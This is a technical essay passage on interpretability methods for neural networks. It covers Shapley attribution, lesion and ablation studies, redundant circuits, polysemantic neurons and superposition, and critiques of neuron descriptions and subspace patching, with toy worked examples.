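$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

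The values add up to the difference between the intact network and the fully ablated one. Interchangeable neurons get equal values, and a neuron that never has an effect gets zero.

However, p and q also get one half each when the network needs both of them, because whichever neuron is restored second then gets all the credit. The Shapley value thus divides the total sensibly in both cases, but a researcher still needs the interaction to distinguish redundancy from joint necessity.

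The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and each further neuron doubles the number. For the 36,864 MLP neurons of BERT base, the number of subsets has 11,098 digits. Researchers therefore average over random orders of the neurons. Each order provides one measurement for every neuron, and the average approaches the true value as the number of orders grows.

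*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses two shortcuts to make this practical for image networks. Ghorbani and Zou ablate neurons one after another in a random order, and once the network has nearly stopped working, they count all the remaining contributions as zero. They also stop sampling a neuron once they are confident it is inside or outside the top 100. In a network with 2,976 filters, this second shortcut reduced the samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000.

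They applied the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, each of which produces a whole feature map. Replacing the outputs of the top 10 filters with their means lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and replacing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The ranking clearly finds filters that matter, but this result alone doesn't show that considering interactions was necessary, since ranking filters by single ablations might have found many of the same ones.

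Stopping early also changes what the values measure. If a network fails after losing a tenth of its filters, a filter gets credit only in the orders that remove it among the first tenth, so the values mostly reflect how filters matter in lightly damaged networks.

### When a second lesion repairs the first

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single and multiple lesions in a small network that plays Space Invaders. The network has 12 inputs and six output neurons, one for each action. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

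Silencing neuron 0, which stands for "no action", had little effect on the score. Cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, even though silencing the whole neuron removes that self-connection too. Input −4 excites neuron 0, while the self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player too often does nothing. If the connection from input −4 is cut as well, neuron 0 stays quiet and the network plays normally again. Neurologists call this a paradoxical lesion effect.

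Simplifying normal play to 1 and poor play to 0 gives four cases:

| Intact connections | Performance |
|---|---|
| Loop and input | 1 |
| Loop only | 1 |
| Input only | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

Restoring the loop first adds 0 and restoring it second adds 1, so its Shapley value is ½. Restoring the input first subtracts 1 and restoring it second changes nothing, so its value is −½. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the real values from 1,000 random orders and found the same signs. The input connection had a large negative value, although cutting it alone did no harm.

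Neuron 0 itself came first in the Shapley ranking of neurons, which is harder to interpret. The account of the loop explains why cutting the loop does damage. It doesn't explain why losing neuron 0 matters when other neurons are missing too, because a silenced neuron can't be overactive. Fakhar and Hilgetag consider the Shapley ranking more accurate than the one from single lesions. I would put less weight on that comparison than on the mechanism they found, because the two rankings measure different things. Single lesions measure a neuron's effect in an otherwise intact network, while the Shapley value averages its effect over versions of the network that are missing, on average, half their neurons.

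### Every subset of twelve neurons

For a small group, a researcher can test every subset instead of sampling. Yavuz did this in a second study, on two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" The model has to identify France, then Paris. The study was inspired by a demonstration in which removing 18 neurons changed a larger model's answer to a Lion King riddle.

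The margin was the logit of the right answer ("Paris") minus that of the intermediate one ("France"). An intervention "flips" the answer if it makes the margin negative. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and patched in their values from a prompt that asked only for the first step. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of each group, always intervening at the last token.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
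|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 | 7 | 7 |

No question needed all 12 neurons, and in 8 of the 28 flipped cases a single neuron was enough. If two subsets with no neuron in common are each enough to cause the change, neither can be called the group responsible for it.

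When Yavuz let the models generate text with all 12 neurons patched, the reply began with the intermediate answer for 9, 9 and 8 questions. Yavuz did not run this test on the disjoint subsets. Part of the patch's effect was general disruption, because values from a different two-step question unrelated to France typically lowered the margin by 85% to 92%.

### How the margin affects the count

Whether disjoint subsets exist depends heavily on how confident the model was to begin with. Suppose 12 neurons each lower the margin by 0.5 and their effects add up:

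| Clean margin | Neurons needed to flip the answer | Can disjoint subsets flip it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 | yes, up to four of them |
| 3.2 | 7 | no, any two share at least two neurons |
| 6.5 | more than 12 | no subset flips it |

The neurons do the same thing in all three rows. If all the effects are positive and add up, two disjoint subsets can each flip the answer on their own only if the whole group's effect is more than twice the clean margin.

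Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped cases with a clean margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. The four questions that never flipped all had margins of at least 4.6. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results, so the finding is exploratory, but it suggests that Qwen's low count is partly due to its larger margins. Qwen's count would also have been four instead of three if exact ties had counted as flips.

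The real effects didn't quite add up. A subset's joint effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' single effects. This makes disjoint flipping subsets more likely, because half of the neurons in a group can produce more than half of its joint effect. Very few pairs had a measurable interaction, but a group of 12 contains 66 pairs, so an average interaction of −0.05 logits would reduce the joint effect by 3.3 logits without any single pair standing out from the numerical noise.

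This small, single-author study used at most 11 questions per model and models with under 2 billion parameters. Yavuz chose neurons for their measured or estimated individual effects, so a pair that matters only when both neurons change, like p and q under the first rule, would probably not have been included in a group. The search was also confined to those 12 neurons. While finding two disjoint subsets among them proves that neither is unique, finding none doesn't prove uniqueness, because other neurons in the model might also flip the answer.

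### Many circuits for one task

Redundancy produces several equally good circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. If a network contains ten OR gates with two inputs each, there are 1,024 correct circuits of the same minimal size.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in 536 ways on average. When they widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons,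 the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Those numbers probably overstate the disagreement between explanations, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. But even choosing the sparsest circuit left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may differ from language models. They found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, up to about four, and a language model learns far more tasks than that.

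Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2. They trained a mask to select connections that could perform the indirect object task with all others set to zero, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96 (4.1% of their union), but both gave the right name every time.

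The circuits shared twice as many connections as expected by chance, even though the training discouraged overlap. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but they report that the model has about 32,500 connections, so two random selections of these sizes would share about 46.

They conclude that the model contains several mechanisms that each support the task in normal operation, unlike backups that become active only after an ablation. But in one of their own tests, removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, slightly below chance, although all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remained. If the two circuits were redundant in the way that p and q are, the second should still have performed the task. Perhaps both depend on the 96 shared connections, or perhaps the second works only when the rest of the model is inactive. Removing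 just the shared connections would help decide between these explanations.

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of only three connections that form a path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. The circuit achieved 86.7% accuracy on its own. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. They take this to mean that none of the three is indispensable. The pattern is puzzling because removing one connection should already break the path.

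### Real redundancy or too many possibilities?

Some alternative circuits may exist only because there are so many subsets of components. Forty components have about 1.1 trillion subsets. If every subset's contributions to the margin add up to between −20 and 20, each interval of width 0.01 in that range contains about 275 million subsets on average. A search can therefore find many subsets with the right total, whether or not they correspond to separate mechanisms. Chen and colleagues base their theoretical explanation on this kind of coincidence. The pruning experiment that found a circuit for a meaningless rule about names is another warning that a flexible search can succeed too easily.

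Different circuits can also be partial descriptions of one redundant mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using 75 circuits from five Pythia models. They found the circuits with prompts that required copying a word from earlier in the sequence, and they varied how common the words were. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. They explain that when two connections are redundant, a pruning method has to keep one of them, and a small change in the prompts can change which one it keeps.

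The same pattern appeared on subject–verb agreement, but it may not be general. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when they search for circuits and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher with two different circuits therefore has to test each one on the other's inputs, because comparing their components can't show whether they do the same thing.

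The number of valid circuits also depends on how closely a circuit has to match the full model. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched for the smallest sufficient set of neurons in a simulated network with wiring based on a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system. The search found one smallest set at a tolerance of 0.05, but at least three sets of 148 or 149 neurons at 0.10. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect with another pruning method in GPT-2. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair of circuits from different random starts shared 6% of their connections. When circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34%.

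## Can a neuron's function be read from its effects?

A researcher can know that a behaviour fails without a particular neuron and still not know what the neuron does. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made this point in their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied the methods of neuroscience, including lesions, to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely.

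### Transistors for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each game. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. By the usual reasoning, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would be a Donkey Kong transistor.

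But each transistor in the chip is part of some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that any program can use, so none is specific to a game. Suppose that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts decimal numbers. Removing a transistor needed for decimal subtraction would then stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two running, so the lesion would pass a test for specificity. But it would also stop any other program that subtracts decimal numbers, such as a tax program. Three games are too few to show what they have in common with other programs.

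The analogy between the chip and a neural network is open to dispute. The chip keeps its games in memory, separate from its transistors, so a transistor could hardly be specific to one game. A language model has no separate program, and training changes its weights, so a neuron can come to serve a single purpose. Jonas and Kording accept that a brain isn't a processor, but they argue that if a method misleads us about a system we understand, we should trust it less on one we don't. That seems right as a warning about inferring a neuron's function from the effects of damaging it, although we can't use the chip to estimate how often that inference fails in a neural network.

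BERT's coordinates 308 and 381 could have misled researchers in the same way. There is stronger evidence for the function of the LSTM's plural unit, because Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how it stores the subject's grammatical number and passes it on. The equivalent for the chip would be tracing the wires to the adder.

### Three features in two neurons

A neuron might also have no single function. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in toy models. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

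An invented layer has two neurons and three features: plural subjects, questions and French text. Each feature sets the two neurons to a fixed pair of values. The next layer computes a reading for each feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the feature's value for that neuron, adding the two products, and replacing a negative result with zero. The last three columns show each feature's reading when it is the only feature present.

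| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Intact | Neuron 1 zeroed | Neuron 2 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Question | −0.96 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| French text | 0.28 | −0.96 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

For a plural subject, the reading is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 1. The reading for "question" on the same input is −0.96 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.60 = −0.6, which becomes zero, so the intact layer causes no error. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. When a question has a plural subject, the activations add up to −0.16 and 0.88, and the next layer's reading for each feature is 0.40 instead of 1.

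Zeroing neuron 1 weakens all three features and removes none of them. A researcher who tested only agreement would see the plural signal fall by 64% and might call it a plural neuron, although zeroing damages the question signal more. Zeroing also creates a false plural signal when the only feature present is a question. The one surviving activation is 0.28, from which the next layer computes 0.17 for "plural" and 0.08 for "question". The model might then make an agreement error because it has lost information about questions.

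This pattern of damage doesn't prove superposition. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition as only one explanation of why neurons respond to several concepts. Another is that features may point in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. If a layer of two neurons has only two features, one that sets the neurons to 0.71 and 0.71 and another that sets them to 0.71 and −0.71, both neurons respond to both features. Zeroing either neuron halves the readings of both features, even though the layer has no more features than neurons and therefore no superposition.

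### When the examples mislead

Researchers often guess what a neuron represents by reading the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this on the same BERT neurons using several collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and questions from Quora. A neuron often seemed to encode one simple concept in one collection and a different one in another. The same thing happened with directions that combined many neurons.

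"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the narrowness of any one collection of text. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on song titles, 2.8 on questions about money and close to 0 on most other text. In a collection of encyclopedia articles, its top ten sentences are all song titles. In a collection of users' questions, they are all about money. A researcher who looked at only one collection would see a consistent list and misjudge the neuron as a whole. BERT's geometry makes this worse because similar sentences have nearby vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

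Their evidence is about activation, not effects, but the lesson also applies to ablation. If a researcher zeroes the hypothetical neuron while the model reads encyclopedia articles, performance will suffer mainly around song titles. A held-out test set from the same articles will show the same pattern, which will reinforce the mistaken conclusion that the neuron's function is specific to song titles.

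### Testing written explanations

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of each of about 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations, and the researchers scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested these descriptions by observing the neurons and by intervening on them.

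The first test used 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. On average, the neurons activated on only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the words and phrases that activated them fitted those descriptions. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

A description can score high despite these errors because GPT-4's predictions covered only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001", which is wrong about half of what it covers. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.05%, so the error will almost certainly not affect the score.

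In the second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the neurons carry the concept to the output. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a set of neurons carries the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by GPT-4's explanations and patched the top 1%, 6%, and so on up to the whole layer.

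On most tasks, the neurons GPT-4 chose changed the answer about as often as the same number of random neurons. Only the neurons described as responding to numbers did better. Neurons whose activations correlated with the concept did much better than both GPT-4's choices and random neurons, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Ranking neurons by correlation had an advantage because it used activations on the test inputs, but this doesn't explain why GPT-4's choices were hardly better than random ones.

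Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, and they suspect that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. But patching a single neuron is a strict test. If ten neurons each carry a tenth of the information about the year, patching one would leave the answer at "2024", even though "responds to years" would be a fair description of all ten. The group results are stronger evidence against the descriptions, because even the top 1% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 64 neurons.

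### Learned features

If features lie along directions, one solution is to find the directions and intervene on those. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a learned direction and $f_i(h)$ is its strength. In the invented layer, an ideal autoencoder would recover three directions from two neurons. For a French sentence with a plural subject, the activations are 1.08 and −0.36. Subtracting the plural direction leaves 0.28 and −0.96, exactly the code for French text. Ablating a single neuron cannot separate the plural and French features this cleanly.

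Real autoencoders are approximations, and researchers have to show that the directions these autoencoders find are the model's own. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated critique of interpretability research, describes training autoencoders as more art than science and cites AxBench, a benchmark on which they did worse than simple baselines.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, looked for directions in a simpler way. They put the MLP activations for many tokens into the columns of a matrix $A$ and approximated it as a product:

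$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, made up of neurons that tend to be active together, and $Y$ records how strongly each feature is present at each token. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models' output better than autoencoder features did. They also beat the difference between average activations with and without a concept, a strong baseline because it uses labels. Related features reused the same combinations of neurons, so on this account it is not arbitrary which neurons represent a feature, although the meaning belongs to the combination.

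Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model relies on it at its usual strength. A more basic doubt comes from the post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which discusses the idea that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model. It points out that a model could be built from such features without most of them meaning anything to a person. In that case, replacing neurons with features would make the model's parts easier to catalogue but not easier to interpret.

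### The case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers abandoned neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was one of the researchers behind OpenAI's neuron descriptions. He claims that the classic examples of polysemantic neurons misled the field. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape that they share.

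A comment on the post about superposition gives a hypothetical example of the same mistake. A researcher finds a neuron that becomes more active both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and concludes that the neuron is polysemantic, although it actually tracks entropy.

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and adds related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If the patterns that activate a neuron are related, an ablation that damages the processing of several of them might reveal a common function, whereas under superposition there would be none.

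Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

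Sampling error in 500 neurons is only about four percentage points, so the standard for "one main meaning" matters much more than the sample. As thezvi points out, the old and new figures for language models aren't directly comparable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. "Do it yourself" may well have grown out of "iy", but a researcher who ablates the neuron still has to check for effects on both. Applying Huang and colleagues' two tests to the new descriptions would give a fairer comparison with 2023 than either percentage.

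*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. To test sparsity, the team kept only the most active neurons at each token and zeroed the rest. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports the main result: keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a Qwen model that are selected for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. The team did not change the part of the model that is always active. Most weak activations therefore matter little on average, and a description that covers only strong ones may be enough for many purposes. But a small average increase in loss can include serious damage to a few tokens, and it doesn't show that the descriptions are right.

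inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 other open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have so many more. Neurons may therefore get sparser as models grow while any one prediction gets harder to explain. Nanda's other objection, reported by Hindustan Times, is related: a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite unexpected in combination with a neuron for socks, so a list of individual meanings may never give a complete picture.

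### Reading what a neuron writes

All these audits depend heavily on what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) start instead from what the neuron adds to the residual stream, then test their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about a password cracker and in another about the author of a Gospel. It writes "John" in both cases (the password cracker is called John the Ripper), so it is less polysemantic than those prompts suggest. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

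They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This counts against the kind of superposition in the invented layer, where a plural subject makes neuron 1 add 0.64 to the reading for "plural" but also 0.22 to the reading for "French", and neuron 2 has to cancel the 0.22. If Llama's neurons worked like this, unrelated contributions should be common, although a count that ignored weak ones could miss them. Arora and colleagues' small agreement circuits are also evidence in favour of neurons, at least compared with the coordinates of an MLP's output.

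Shone and Dunlap agree with the other side that facts are spread across many neurons, since making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But they say these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If they are right, a neuron can be interpretable even when ablating it alone barely affects the answer.

### Scar and Simba

The essay's best-known intervention used a riddle about *The Lion King*. According to Yavuz, Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar", the villain, but answered "Simba", the hero, after Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with the group removed and 0.91 with 18 random neurons removed from the same layers. Yavuz notes that the public account doesn't report which replacement value Goodfire used or how it settled on 18 neurons.

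The experiment shows that the group matters for this answer, but the group's name is harder to justify. Simba is also a character in *The Lion King*, so the model evidently still had information about the film. Removing the group seems to have broken the step from Simba to Scar. A neuron that helps with this step could be active whenever the film comes up without representing it.

It might not be specific to that step either. The three smaller models in Yavuz's two-step study recalled nearly all the separate facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly, and when they erred, they typically gave the intermediate answer. A model might therefore output "Simba" if its second step were weakened in almost any way. When Yavuz zeroed groups of 12 neurons in these models, the logit of the right answer typically fell by 5.4, while that of the intermediate answer rose by only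 2.7. On a question about where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, one model switched from "Italy" to "France", which is neither the right answer nor the intermediate one (Leonardo).

The control with random neurons can't rule this out, just as it couldn't for Yavuz's capital-city neurons. A better test would remove the 18 neurons while the model answers simple questions about the film and riddles about other films. In Yavuz's models, patching groups of neurons on their own question lowered the margin by 152% to 189%, but patching the same neurons on other two-step questions lowered it by only 9% to 18%. A similar result for the 18 neurons would support Goodfire's label, although it still wouldn't show whether the neurons are specific to the film or to the relationship between its characters.

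### Directions that open a dormant path

Interventions on learned directions can also mislead. To patch a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher replaces only the part of the activation vector that lies along it:

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{source} - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A network with three hidden neurons illustrates how. Let $x$ be 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. The hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals $x$. Neuron 1 encodes whether the subject is singular or plural but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The output therefore depends on the subject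 only through neuron 3. The table shows the results of patching from a singular sentence into a plural one.

| Patched from the singular sentence | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The last patch completely reverses the output without changing neuron 3. The activation along the patched direction differs between singular and plural sentences only because of neuron 1, but patching it also moves neuron 2 to −1, which changes the output. A researcher would conclude that this direction carries grammatical number to the output, although the intact network never uses it that way. Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small, where patching one direction inside an MLP layer changed the answer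 on the indirect object task even though patching the whole layer had hardly any effect.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that even an intuitive, correct explanation can qualify as an illusion if the definition requires only that a direction split into a disconnected part and a dormant part. The toy network illustrates the problem, because neuron 3 itself can be split this way:

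$$(0, 0, 1) = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

The first part has no effect on the output, since 2 × (−1/3) + 2/3 = 0. The second part never varies, since −x/3 + x/3 = 0. Yet neuron 3 is the one the network uses. Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

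The one remaining difference between the two patches that reverse the output is that patching the direction pushes neuron 2 to a value it never normally takes, while patching neuron 3 keeps every neuron within its usual range. This favours neuron 3 only if neurons are the natural units. They arguably are in an MLP's hidden layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. In the residual stream, a single coordinate is just another direction, and patching it can activate a dormant path in the same way.
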